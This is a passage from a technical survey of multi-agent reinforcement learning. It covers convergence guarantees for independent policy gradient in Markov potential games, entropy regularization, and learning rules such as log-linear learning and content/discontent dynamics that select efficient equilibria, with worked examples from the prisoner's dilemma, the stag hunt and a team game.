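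Leonardos and colleagues first show that ∇ᵢVᵢ = ∇ᵢΦ, because Uᵢ does not depend on πᵢ and so drops out of the gradient. The agents' separate updates therefore add up to one step of gradient ascent on Φ.

Each step raises the potential, provided the agents do not overshoot. The gradient of Φ changes by at most β = 2nγA/(1 − γ)³ times the change in the joint policy, where n is the number of agents and A is the largest number of actions available to any of them. With η = 1/β, an update that moves the joint policy by a distance x raises Φ by at least x²/(2β). The potential has an upper limit, so the agents eventually reach a point where an update barely moves them.

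At such a stationary point, no agent can gain by a small change of policy. A large change might still pay, and the last part of the proof rules this out with a property called gradient dominance:

Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ D/(1 − γ) × (the largest gain that the gradient predicts for agent i).

The bound holds for every alternative policy π′ᵢ. While the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where the gradient weights the benefit of each action by how often the agent visits that state. If the gradient shows no gain and the agent visits every state, no action in any state improves on the current policy, which is the usual test for optimality. The constant D accounts for rarely visited states. It is the largest ratio between the discounted share of time a policy spends in a state and the probability of starting there. With ten equally likely starting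 states, D is at most 10.

A stationary point of the potential Φ is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and a nearly stationary point is an ε-equilibrium. But gradient dominance holds only for changes by one agent while the others stay fixed, so the proof does not show that the agents reach the global maximum of Φ.

### How fast

Leonardos and colleagues prove that agents with exact gradients meet an ε-equilibrium within

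T = 16nγD²SAΦₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

updates, where S is the number of states and Φₘₐₓ bounds the potential. For two agents with two actions each, ten equally likely starting states, γ = 0.9, a potential of at most 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to almost six trillion. The bound is polynomial, but it is no use for planning a training run.

In *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) removed the explicit dependence on the number of states from the bound on updates. In the standard update, an agent learns slowly in states that it rarely visits, because the gradient there is small. Their agents adjust their action probabilities by the estimated value of each action, without weighting by how often they visit the state. When all agents receive the same reward, the bound for the same example falls to about 40 million updates, times an unspecified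 constant. They also cover very large state spaces, assuming that the value of an agent's action, averaged over what the others do, is a linear function of known features under every joint policy.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, study a multiplicative update. Each agent multiplies the probability of an action by an exponential factor that grows with the action's advantage over the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For a one-shot game with n agents, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a potential between 0 and Φₘₐₓ, they show that the average gain available to a deviating agent over K rounds is at most

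(2Φₘₐₓ/K) × (1 + 2√n/(cδ)).

Here c is the smallest probability that any agent gives to its best actions during learning, and δ is the smallest lead of a best action over the next best. In the team game with its payoffs halved, Φₘₐₓ is 1. If both agents start with a 50% chance of playing a, then c = 0.5, δ = 0.25, and the bound is about 47/K. If they both start at 35%, just above the threshold of 1/3, then c = 0.35, δ = 0.025, and the bound rises to about 648/K.

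The theorem for several states assumes that values are exact, that stationary points are isolated, that the agents visit every state under every policy, and that δ does not shrink to zero in the limit. In an experiment with three agents and random common rewards, Sun and colleagues found that δ settled at a positive value. The fast rate applies only after a finite number of rounds, and nobody can compute that number in advance.

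| Result | Updates or samples needed | Factor for halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues, exact gradients | order 1/ε² | 4 |
| Leonardos and colleagues, sampled gradients | order 1/ε⁶ | 64 |
| Ding and colleagues, exact values | order 1/ε² | 4 |
| Ding and colleagues, samples and linear features | order 1/ε⁵ | 32 |
| Sun and colleagues, exact values | order 1/ε, eventually | 2 |

The results in the first four rows guarantee only that some joint policy reached during learning is an ε-equilibrium, and the result in the last row bounds an average over time, so none of them establishes last-iterate convergence. Ding and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for two agents that have identical rewards and use an "optimistic" gradient method, but they give no convergence rate for the final policies. The same method converges in two-player zero-sum games, so the agents can use it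 without being told which of the two kinds of game they are in.

### A potential in every state is not enough

A stochastic game can lack a potential even when the payoff table in each state has one. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states, in which each agent picks 0 or 1. In state 0, agent A receives 2 and agent B receives nothing, whatever they pick, and in state 1 the rewards are reversed. Each table has a potential because the agents' choices don't affect the immediate reward. Play stays in the same state if the choices match and switches if they differ.

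In state 0, A wants the choices to match and B wants them to differ. Whatever fixed action A chooses, B can pick the other and move play to state 1, so the game has no equilibrium in deterministic policies. Every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, because the agents can start from policies that maximise Φ and replace their random policies one at a time with deterministic best replies, without lowering Φ. The example is therefore not a Markov potential game.

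A game can lack an exact potential even when its agents agree about the states. In another example, two agents want to choose the same action but disagree about which. One joint action keeps them in this state, and any other sends them to a final state for good. Part of each agent's reward depends only on its partner's action. In a one-shot game, that part would not affect the agent's incentives, but here the agent's own policy determines how long the two remain in the first state, and so how often it collects that part. The game has no exact potential, but it has a weaker, "ordinal" one, which rises whenever a deviating agent gains, though not by the same amount. Policy gradient still converges in such games, but Leonardos and colleagues claim only convergence in the limit, without a rate.

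Conversely, a game can have a potential overall even if one of its states is zero-sum. This happens, for example, if each agent receives in the next step what its opponent earned in that state, adjusted for discounting.

A designer can rely on either of two sufficient conditions, both of which require every state's reward table to have a potential. The first is that the agents' actions do not affect which state comes next. The second allows actions to affect the next state, but requires that no agent can use this influence to change the discounted total of the reward terms that depend only on the other agents. If all agents receive the same reward, the second condition holds because there are no such terms.

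### When the equilibrium is not the optimum

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, examine how far such guarantees can go for agents on a network that all want to maximise the group's long-run average reward. One of their examples is the team game. If the agents play a with probabilities p and q, the average reward is

J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

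The gradient is (3q − 1, 3p − 1), which gives the same threshold of 1/3 as before. Agents that both start below it move towards p = q = 0, where they earn 1 instead of 2. To earn 2, both must change together, but neither agent's gradient measures the effect of a joint change. Zhang and colleagues call this obstacle multiagency.

A central controller avoids getting stuck at an inferior local optimum because the average reward, 2x(a, a) + x(b, b), is linear in the probabilities x of the four joint actions and therefore has no such optimum. Separate agents can only produce joint probabilities that are products of their individual action probabilities.

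It is possible to work out exactly which starting points lead to the worse outcome. Suppose both agents follow the gradient continuously and at equal speed, so that dp/dt = 3q − 1 and dq/dt = 3p − 1. Adding and subtracting these equations gives

d(p + q)/dt = 3(p + q) − 2 and d(p − q)/dt = −3(p − q).

The difference between the agents shrinks, while their sum moves away from 2/3. Starts with p + q above 2/3 end at the outcome worth 2, and starts below it end at the outcome worth 1. The second region is a triangle with sides of 2/3, so it covers ½ × (2/3)² = 2/9 of the square, or about 22%. From a uniformly random start, the agents expect to end up with 16/9, or about 1.78. (Unequal learning rates move the dividing line, and random exploration can carry the agents across it.)

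The problem also arises in games with more than one state. In a second example, each agent can stay at home and earn 1 per step, or go to a meeting place and earn nothing while it waits. If both are at the meeting place, each usually moves on to a state where it earns 10. The group averages 6.18 per step when both always set out and 1.87 when both always stay at home. But if both almost always stay at home, an agent that raises its probability of setting out by 0.01 lowers the group's average by about 0.05, because its partner is hardly ever there to meet it. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient learners that start close enough to always staying at home converge to it.

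### When agents cannot see the state

In the team game, the learners at least end at an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues show that a stationary point need not be an equilibrium if an agent can't observe all the relevant information.

In their example, only agent 1 has a choice. A hidden position is L, M or R, and the group earns 1 per step at L or R and nothing at M. The action "left" keeps the position at L if it is there, and otherwise moves it one place towards L. "Right" does the same towards R. Agent 1 cannot see the position, so its whole policy is a single number p, the probability of going left. The long-run average reward is

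J(p) = 1 − p(1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − p)).

At p = 1/2, the three positions are equally likely, J is 2/3 and its gradient is zero. But at p = 1/4 the average is 10/13, or about 0.77, so agent 1 can gain by changing only its own policy. It does better still by nearly always going the same way, averaging about 0.99 at p = 0.01.

Gradient dominance fails here because the agent has to use the same probability in all three places. Going left is better than average at L and worse than average by the same amount at R, so the two effects cancel in the gradient. An agent that could see its position would have a separate probability for each place, and would learn to go left at L and right at R. Better value estimates would not help, since the gradient is zero even when agent 1 has the exact values.

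The example is weaker evidence of what learners will do in practice, because p = 1/2 is the minimum of J and any small disturbance sets the agent moving towards a better policy. But many algorithms start with uniform probabilities, and an agent that starts there and follows exact gradients will stay there. In general, a designer can't conclude from vanished gradients that the agents are at an equilibrium.

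For this reason, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the gradient becomes small when agents learn from ordinary rewards and information about neighbours within k links. However long the agents train, some error remains from the limited features in the value estimates and some from ignoring distant agents, whose influence must fade with distance. A larger k reduces the error from ignoring distant agents but can increase the error from limited features. In a simulation of machines arranged in a line, with 16 features per agent, the average reward was 0.676 for k = 1 and 0.392 for k = 3.

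### Adding entropy

To obtain convergence to a global optimum, Zhang and colleagues change what the agents maximise. The new objective is

J(π) + ι · Σᵢ Σₛ ωᵢ(s) · h(πᵢ(·|s)),

where h(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) is the entropy of an agent's action probabilities in a state, ωᵢ(s) is a fixed weight on that state, and ι sets the strength of the whole term. Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when it chooses uniformly. It is also strictly concave, so a large enough ι turns a landscape with several peaks into one with a single peak.

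The condition is ι > L/ωₘᵢₙ, where L bounds how sharply J can curve upwards and ωₘᵢₙ is the smallest state weight, which must be positive. Under every joint policy, the system must also pass through all its states, and the effect of its starting point must fade at a uniform rate. Agents' influence on one another must weaken with distance, the value estimates must stay bounded, and each agent must keep the probability of every action above some fixed δ throughout learning. The final policies then approach the optimum of the new objective, apart from the same two errors. That optimum is the best among policies that the separate agents can carry out within the explored region, and a central controller might do better.

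The team game shows how much can be lost by using the new objective. In this game, the sum of J and the entropy term is concave once ι exceeds 0.75. The proof by Zhang and colleagues would require a threshold of 1.5, even with the exact curvature of J, because it uses a looser bound on the curvature of entropy. Their general formula for L, which uses only the size of the game, the rewards and the mixing speed, gives a threshold of about 160.

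| Strength ι | Probability of a at the new optimum | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 160 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

At 1.5, the agents already earn less than the 1 they would get at the equilibrium that entropy was meant to help them avoid. A weaker term works much better in this game. At 0.5, the objective is no longer concave, but it still has only one stationary point, where the agents earn 1.92. At 0.3, a second peak appears near b, and the outcome again depends on the starting point. The theorem therefore gives a sufficient strength that can be far too high, and finding a good one requires knowledge of the particular game.

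Strong entropy makes the outcome worse in the hidden-position example. J and the entropy are both symmetric around p = 1/2, so once their sum is concave, its only peak is at 1/2. With ι above about 0.9, agent 1 converges from every starting point to this policy, which has the lowest average reward. Zhang and colleagues themselves call strong entropy "a remedy rather than a universal fix".

### Two other kinds of structure

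Value decomposition is a common approach for teams that train together and act separately. A central learner estimates the value Q(s, a) of each joint action a in state s by combining one function Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) per agent. These functions must be combined so that when each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ, the resulting joint action has the highest Q. Ten agents with five actions each can then choose their joint action by comparing 50 values per state instead of nearly ten million.

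The simplest way to meet the requirement is to make Q the sum of the Qᵢ. A more flexible method, QMIX, allows any function of the Qᵢ that never decreases when one of them rises. Under either method, the action with the highest Qᵢ must be at least as good for the team as any alternative, whatever the partners do in that state. This is false in the team game, where a is the better reply to a and b is the better reply to b, so neither method can represent the game's table.

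A learner can still fit a sum to the table, but the result depends on the data. If both agents play *a* half the time, the best fit assigns *a* the higher value for each agent. If they play *a* one time in ten, *a* averages 0.2 and *b* averages 0.9, so *b* gets the higher fitted value. The higher-valued action changes when the agents play *a* one third of the time, the same threshold as for independent learners. If the assumption holds, as it does when two robots earn a reward only if both lift a box, no agent needs to guess what its partner will do.

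Variational stability does not require common rewards, or even a potential. For a one-shot game, let vᵢ(x) be the gradient of agent i's payoff with respect to its own policy when the agents play x. A joint policy x\* is variationally stable if

Σᵢ vᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − xᵢ\*) < 0 for every joint policy x other than x\*.

The agents' gradients, taken together, then always point towards x\*. If the agents follow them at equal speed, the sum on the left-hand side bounds the rate of change of half the squared distance to x\*, so the distance keeps falling and the policies in use converge. The condition also implies that x\* is the only Nash equilibrium. At any other equilibrium, no agent would gain by moving towards its part of x\*, so the sum would be zero or positive, which violates the condition.

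The prisoner's dilemma satisfies the condition at mutual defection. If the agents cooperate with probabilities p and q, the sum is −p − q − 2pq, which is negative unless both always defect. The stag hunt and the team game have two pure equilibria each, so they satisfy the condition only for starting points close to one of them. In the game where one agent wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, the sum for the equilibrium is zero at every pair of strategies, and gradient learners circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

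Variational stability gives last-iterate convergence, but a designer must first make sure that the stable point is the desired one. Stability is also harder to check in games with several states, where an agent's return is no longer linear in its own policy.

### Choosing the rewards

A designer can test whether a one-shot game has a potential by checking loops of four cells, in which two agents take turns switching between two actions. A potential exists exactly when the gains of the agents that move add up to zero round every such loop. In the prisoner's dilemma, starting from mutual cooperation, the gains are 2, 1, −1 and −2, which add up to zero. In the coin game, every move in one direction round the loop gains 2, so the total is 8 and no potential exists. For a game with several states, the designer can run this test in each state and then check one of the two sufficient conditions.

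It is easier to build a potential than to look for one. If the designer controls the rewards, giving every agent the group's total turns any game into a team game with that total as its potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches to cooperating raises the total from 2 to 5 against a defector, and from 5 to 6 against a cooperator, so cooperating is always better. In the stag hunt, stag becomes the better choice as soon as the partner hunts stag with probability above 1/6 instead of 2/3. With gradient learners of equal speed, the shares of starting points that lead to the highest total are:

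| Game | Own rewards | Shared total |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | all |
| Stag hunt | 2/9 | 17/18 |
| Team game | 7/9 | 7/9 |

Sharing the total reward removes conflicts of interest, but the team game has none, so its remaining difficulty is coordination. That difficulty also depends on the size of the rewards. If the agents earned 9 instead of 2 when both play a, only 2% of starting points would lead to the worse equilibrium. With the original rewards, fining the agents 10 for every mismatch would raise the share from 22% to about 46%, because they would lose more by leaving the worse equilibrium.

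When each agent in a large group receives the shared total as its reward, most of the variation in that reward comes from what the others do, so the agent needs many samples to detect its own effect. One remedy for one-shot games is to reward each agent with the difference between the actual total and what the total would have been if that agent had taken some default action. The subtracted part depends only on the other agents' actions, so the potential stays the same.

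With several states, this subtraction can destroy the potential for the reason Leonardos and colleagues identified. An agent's actions influence which states arise, and therefore how much the designer subtracts later. The designer can avoid this by leaving the reward alone and subtracting the term from the agent's gradient estimate, which reduces the estimate's noise without changing its average. Bonuses for progress are safe if they have the form γF(s′) − F(s), where F is a bounded function of the state. Over an infinite run, their discounted sum is −F(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, regardless of the agents' policies.

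## Learning rules that pick out the best outcome

In the team game, the starting point determines which equilibrium gradient learners reach, and more than a fifth of starting points lead to the worse one. Once there, neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Agents that sometimes choose an action that looks worse can escape, and a designer can set the probabilities of such choices so that long-run play favours one outcome.

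### Log-linear learning

In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent revises its action in each round while the others repeat theirs. The revising agent works out what each of its actions would earn against the others' current actions, and picks action x with probability

exp(uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(uᵢ(y, a₋ᵢ)/τ),

where the sum runs over all its actions y. The temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. If the partner plays b in the team game, a earns 0 and b earns 1, so the agent still picks a with probability 27% at τ = 1 but only 1.8% at τ = 0.25.

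Jaleel and Shamma (2018) recall in *Path to Stochastic Stability* that if the game has a potential Φ, the long-run share of rounds that the agents spend on joint action a is proportional to exp(Φ(a)/τ). For two joint actions that differ only in agent i's action, the probability of moving from the first to the second, divided by the probability of moving back, is exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is agent i's gain from the move. This gain equals the rise in Φ, so with these shares play moves equally often in both directions, and the shares stay constant.

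In the team game, the potential is 2 when both play a, 1 when both play b and 0 otherwise. At τ = 1, the best outcome therefore has a share of e²/(e² + e + 2), or 61%. The last column shows how long agents that start at the worse equilibrium take on average to reach the better one:

| Temperature τ | Both play a | Both play b | Rounds to get from b to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 12% | 18 |
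| 0.25 | 98% | 1.8% | 112 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 44,000 |

For the agents to leave the worse equilibrium, one of them has to switch to action a even though this lowers its payoff by 1, which happens with a probability of about exp(−1/τ). About half the time, it then switches back before its partner follows. Lowering τ from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the best outcome's share by less than two percentage points and makes the wait to leave the worse equilibrium almost 400 times as long.

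In general, the time needed to escape a group of outcomes is of order exp(H/τ), where H is the size of the barrier the agents must cross. Jaleel and Shamma note that an engineered system with a limited lifetime may never reach its long-run behaviour, and that two rules with the same long-run behaviour can differ greatly before then. They compare log-linear learning with Metropolis learning, in which the revising agent considers one random action. It switches if that action is at least as good as its current one, and otherwise switches with probability exp(−loss/τ).

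Log-linear and Metropolis learning spend the same long-run share of time in each outcome. In the team game at τ = 0.25, Metropolis learners take about 222 rounds to reach the better equilibrium instead of 112, because half of their random picks are the action they already play. But Jaleel and Shamma show that when both rules can get stuck in the same group of outcomes, the barrier to leaving it is never higher under Metropolis learning. At low temperatures, a log-linear learner is unlikely to take any action worse than its best reply, while a Metropolis learner accepts the action it picks unless that action is worse than its current one. Log-linear learners, which evaluate all their actions, can therefore be slower at these temperatures than Metropolis learners, which evaluate only one.

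Log-linear learning favours the outcome with the highest potential, which may not be the best outcome. In the stag hunt, the potential is 2 when both agents hunt hare and 1 when both hunt stag, so at τ = 0.25 they both hunt hare in 98% of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, they both defect in 96% of rounds. A designer can fix this by rewarding every agent with the group's total payoff, if the agents can observe it.

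### Content and discontent agents

On a wind farm, each turbine changes the wind that reaches the others in ways that engineers understand poorly. A turbine can measure its own power output but cannot work out what it would produce at another setting or how its choice affects the farm's total output. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives a learning rule for such agents that uses only each agent's own past actions and payoffs. The rule favours the joint action with the highest total payoff, whether or not that action is an equilibrium.

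The designer first scales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, with 1 itself excluded. Each agent stores a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either "content" or "discontent". The rule has two parameters, a small positive number η and a constant c larger than the number of agents n. Each round goes as follows:

1. A content agent plays its benchmark action with probability 1 − ηᶜ and otherwise tries another action at random. A discontent agent picks any of its actions with equal probability.
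2. A content agent that played its benchmark action and received its benchmark payoff changes nothing.
3. Every other agent makes the action it has just played and the payoff u it has just received its new benchmarks. It becomes content with probability η^(1−u) and discontent otherwise.

An agent is more likely to become content after a high payoff. At η = 0.01, the probability is 63% after a payoff of 0.9, but only 1.6% after a payoff of 0.1.

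Dividing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma by 6 gives 1/2 each for mutual cooperation, 5/6 and 0 when one agent exploits the other, and 1/6 each for mutual defection. If both agents are discontent and receive a total payoff W, they both become content with probability η^(1−u₁) × η^(1−u₂) = η^(2−W), which is η for mutual cooperation, η^(7/6) for exploitation and η^(5/3) for mutual defection. Once both are content, only an experiment can disturb them, and an experiment happens with probability about 2ηᶜ whatever they are playing. The agents therefore settle most often on the outcome with the highest total payoff, and they leave every outcome at about the same low rate, so as η shrinks they spend nearly all their time in mutual cooperation.

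A content agent that experiments with defection earns 5/6 instead of 1/2. But its partner's payoff falls to 0, so the partner almost certainly becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. These random choices soon change the first agent's payoff, and it loses its gain.

Marden and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, a state is stochastically stable if and only if all agents are content, their benchmark payoffs match the payoffs they receive, and their joint action has the highest total payoff. Requiring c > n keeps the periods when all agents are discontent short relative to the settled periods.

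The theorem concerns the limit as η goes to zero, and η may have to be very small for behaviour to come close to that limit. Even at η = 10⁻⁶, agents in the scaled prisoner's dilemma cooperate mutually for only about five-sixths of the long run, because η^(1/6), the relative weight of each exploitative outcome, is still 0.1. Agents that start discontent have roughly a one in six chance of settling on exploitation first. With c just above 2, they then stay there for more than 500 billion rounds on average. Stochastic stability describes shares of time over runs much longer than this, so it is little help in predicting which policies a designer would find after stopping the agents at a given round.

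The proof also assumes that the game is interdependent, meaning that if the agents are divided into any two groups, either group can always change the payoff of someone in the other by changing its own actions, whatever everyone is currently playing. Discontent can then spread from any agent to all the others. Marden and colleagues show what can happen without this assumption, using a game in which two agents each choose A or B. Agent 1 gets 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 gets 1/4 if both play A, 3/4 if both play B, and 0 if their choices differ.

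The highest total payoff is 1, when both agents play B, but both playing A is stochastically stable, with a total of only 3/4. Agent 2 cannot affect agent 1's payoff, so agent 2's discontent never makes agent 1 discontent. Agent 1 is also more likely to become content with a payoff of 1/2 than with 1/4.

Random payoffs are another problem for rules of this kind because, as Chasparis (2017) points out in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, they compare measured payoffs directly with a benchmark, whereas learners that average over many rounds filter out noise. In *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances*, Ramesh, Schmitt and Lygeros (2018) modify the rule so that a content agent ignores any change in payoff up to ρ, the largest change a disturbance can cause. The modified rule selects the joint action with the highest total under its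 most favourable disturbance, which need not be the best on average. If one joint action always yields a total of 1 and another yields 1.1 in rare rounds and 0.9 otherwise, the rule selects the second. The modified rule also requires a stricter form of interdependence, in which agents can change one another's payoffs by more than ρ.

A designer may want the best outcome among equilibria only. *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2012) gives a rule for this that also uses only an agent's own actions and payoffs. If a game has at least one pure equilibrium and no special coincidences in its payoffs, the rule selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If a game has no pure equilibrium, the long-run probability of each joint action depends on its total payoff and on the largest gain any agent could make by deviating. Marden and colleagues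 based their rule on this one.

The three rules select different outcomes in the small games:

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Team game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | both defect | both hunt hare | both play a |
| Pradelski and Young | both defect | both hunt stag | both play a |
| Marden and colleagues | both cooperate | both hunt stag | both play a |

### Finding the best policy for a team

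In a game with several states, a single reward no longer shows how good a policy is, because the policy also affects later states. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) deals with this by dividing time into long phases. Each agent observes the state, its own actions and its own costs, but not the other agents' actions. During a phase, each agent keeps to one deterministic policy apart from occasional random moves. Because all agents do this at once, each faces a stationary environment and can use ordinary Q-learning.

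At the end of the phase, each agent adds up the estimated values of its policy's actions across all states. It compares this score with its aspiration level, the best score from the last W phases minus a small tolerance. If the score meets that level, the agent usually keeps its policy or switches to a better reply, and picks a new policy at random with only a small probability p. If the score falls short, it picks a random policy with a larger probability q. It then discards its value estimates and starts the next phase.

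Yongacoglu and colleagues first analyse an idealised version, in which agents know whether their current joint policy is optimal. From a worse policy, all n agents pick their parts of a given optimal policy together with probability at least R = (q/m)ⁿ, where m is the number of policies that each can choose from. They leave an optimal policy with probability at most np. In the long run, the share of phases spent on optimal policies is therefore at least

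R / (np + R).

In the team game, with two policies per agent and q = 0.5, R is 1/16. Guaranteeing a share of 95% requires p to be at most 1/608. With three agents, three states and three actions, each agent has 27 deterministic policies and R is about 1 in 157,000. The same guarantee requires p to be at most about one in nine million. This is a worst-case bound, and switching to better replies may bring the agents to an optimal policy sooner.

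The theorem for the actual algorithm allows for estimation errors. For any δ > 0, if p is small enough and the phases and the window W are long enough, the probability that the agents' joint policy is optimal eventually stays at or above 1 − δ. The agents must also be able to reach every state from every other through some sequence of joint actions. The window has to be finite because an overly favourable estimate could otherwise set an aspiration level that no policy can meet. If the designer can preset aspiration levels that only optimal policies meet, the joint policy converges to an optimal one with probability 1.

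These results cover all common interest games, in which some joint policies are better for every agent than all the others. Such games include the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first for common interest games with several states in which agents cannot see one another's actions. The agents must start and end their phases together. Chasparis criticised an earlier algorithm with the same kind of phases, arguing that this synchronisation partly defeats the purpose of a distributed method.

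Logit-Q dynamics, which Donmez, Unlu and Sayin published in 2025, extend log-linear learning to stochastic teams. In each state, the agents treat their current Q-value estimates as a payoff table and revise their actions by the log-linear rule. Kiremitci and colleagues note that methods based on a potential do not generally maximise the designer's chosen welfare function.

### One bit per agent

Kiremitci and colleagues' method applies to general stochastic games and lets the designer choose the welfare function. The agents try joint policies at random, and after each trial every agent broadcasts one bit, 1 for "content" or 0 for "discontent".

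A trial lasts K steps. Each agent picks a deterministic policy at random and follows it throughout, except that with a small probability η it takes a random action instead. It uses the states and its own actions and rewards to estimate its return Vᵢ(π) and the highest return it could have obtained against the others' policies. Agents may use any estimation method, and they need not all use the same one.

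If the agent could have gained more than its tolerance εᵢ, it signals 0. Otherwise it signals 1 with probability

ξ^(wᵢ(Cᵢ − gᵢ(Vᵢ(π))))

and 0 the rest of the time. Here wᵢ and gᵢ are the agent's weight and increasing function in the welfare function W, ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that all agents share, and Cᵢ is an upper limit on gᵢ(Vᵢ). Agents with higher returns are therefore more likely to signal 1.

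The agents randomise independently, so the probability that they all signal 1 is the product of their individual probabilities. The exponents add up, which gives

Pr(all signal 1 | π) = ξ^(C − W(π)) if π is an ε-equilibrium, and 0 otherwise,

where C is the weighted sum of the Cᵢ. No agent has to know the others' returns for this product to depend on the welfare of the whole group. Since the agents try all joint policies equally often, an ε-equilibrium π makes up a share of the all-content trials equal to

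exp(β · W(π)) / Σ exp(β · W(π′)), with β = ln(1/ξ),

where the sum runs over all ε-equilibria π′. This has the same form as the long-run distribution of log-linear learning, but with welfare in place of the potential and 1/β in place of the temperature.

In the prisoner's dilemma, let both agents have a tolerance of 2, so that all four cells qualify. Let ξ = 0.1 and Cᵢ = 5, and let welfare be the sum of the payoffs per round:

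| Outcome | Agent 1 signals 1 | Agent 2 signals 1 | Both signal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Only agent 1 cooperates | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Only agent 2 cooperates | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Both defect | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

Mutual cooperation accounts for 0.0001/0.00012001, or 83%, of the trials in which both signal 1. But such trials are rare. Each cell comes up a quarter of the time, so both agents signal 1 in only about one trial in 33,000. A smaller ξ separates the outcomes better but makes these trials rarer still:

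| ξ | Cooperation's share of all-content trials | One all-content trial in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 31 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 33,000 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 390 million |

### Committing to a policy

The agents cannot see one another's policies, so each agent only counts how often it used each of its own policies in the trials where everyone signalled 1. In the example with ξ = 0.1, each agent finds that it cooperated in about 92% of those trials.

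Kiremitci and colleagues give two ways to use the counts. In the explore-and-commit variant, the agents run a fixed number of trials, and then each plays its most-counted policy from then on. In the online variant, each agent calls for exploration before phase k with probability min{1, c/(nk)}, where c is a constant. If any agent does, all agents explore in that phase. Otherwise, each plays its most-counted policy so far.

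The regret bound C₁ + C₂ log T + C₃ηT holds for both variants. For explore-and-commit, the logarithm arises because the probability of committing to a wrong joint policy after κ trials is at most

8N · exp(−2z²κ),

where N is the number of joint policies and z is a constant that depends on the game and on ξ. The agents need this probability to be about 1/T, so κ has to grow only with log T.

However, the constants can be enormous. In the prisoner's dilemma example, z is below 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ even if the agents know their returns exactly. For a run of 10¹⁵ rounds, the theorem requires more than five trillion trials to choose among four cells. Much of that number comes from a loose bound on rare events. Twenty all-content trials would be enough for both agents to find cooperation ahead with a probability above 99.99%, and about 670,000 trials would produce that many on average.

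The proof needs several assumptions beyond a unique best equilibrium and a margin around the tolerance:

- Each function gᵢ must have a bounded slope. The logarithm, which gives the product of returns, meets this condition only if returns stay well above zero. The exploited agent in the prisoner's dilemma gets exactly zero.
- ξ must be below M^(−1/d), where M is the number of ε-equilibria and d is the best one's lead in welfare over the next. In the example, M is 4 and d is 1, so any ξ below 0.25 will do.
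- Trials must be long enough for accurate estimates. All-content trials are so rare that a few false ones could decide the count. In the example, the theorem allows an agent's estimates to miss their accuracy target in fewer than four trials per million.

The margin assumption also rules out a tolerance of exactly 2 here, because an agent that abandons mutual cooperation gains exactly 2. A tolerance of 2.1 would avoid this and leave the figures unchanged.

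### Experiments and the number of policies

Kiremitci and colleagues tested both variants on randomly generated games with three agents, three states and three actions per agent. Each agent has 3³ = 27 deterministic policies, so there are 27³ = 19,683 joint policies. They used a discount factor of 0.8 and averaged the results over 50 runs.

In the first set of tests, tolerance was unlimited. The games had a unique best joint policy, but at least one agent could do much better under a policy that was worse for the group. Whether welfare was the sum or the product of returns, the welfare of the agents' most-counted policies rose quickly and levelled off near the optimum. Explore-and-commit settled sooner than the online variant, which made only about 620,000 exploratory trials in a million phases. In the second set, the tolerance was only 0.001 and the policy with the highest welfare was not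 an equilibrium. The agents' welfare rose towards that of the best equilibrium.

These results took a lot of experience. In the first set, explore-and-commit ran a million trials of 200 steps each, or 200 million steps, and tried each joint policy about 51 times on average. The theorem may not explain the success. For the sum of returns, ξ was about 0.79. With that value and 19,683 candidate joint policies, the theorem's condition requires the best joint policy to lead the second best by at least 43. The agents' settings capped the total at 150, so a lead that large is unlikely among so many policies.

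The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states instead of three, the same three agents would have 3³⁰ joint policies, or about 200 trillion. An agent needs to store counts only for policies it has tried, but this doesn't shorten the search. Kiremitci and colleagues suggest restricting the agents to a smaller class of policies, at the risk of excluding the best one.

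### Ties and false signals

If two equilibria tie for the highest welfare, agents that each count only their own actions can fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents are rewarded only when their actions differ. In the trials where both were content, each agent finds that it played its two actions about equally often. It then commits to one largely by chance, so both agents may well choose the same action and earn no reward. If they could see each other's actions, they could count joint policies instead and agree on one.

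Near-ties are also a problem. With four candidates and a lead of only 0.1, ξ would have to be below about one in a million. If the best total were 6 and C were 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma, all agents would then signal 1 on the best policy with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. Log-linear learners handle ties better because each responds to its partner's current action when revising its own. If the temperature is low, they spend most of their time at one of the two best outcomes in the game where actions have to differ.

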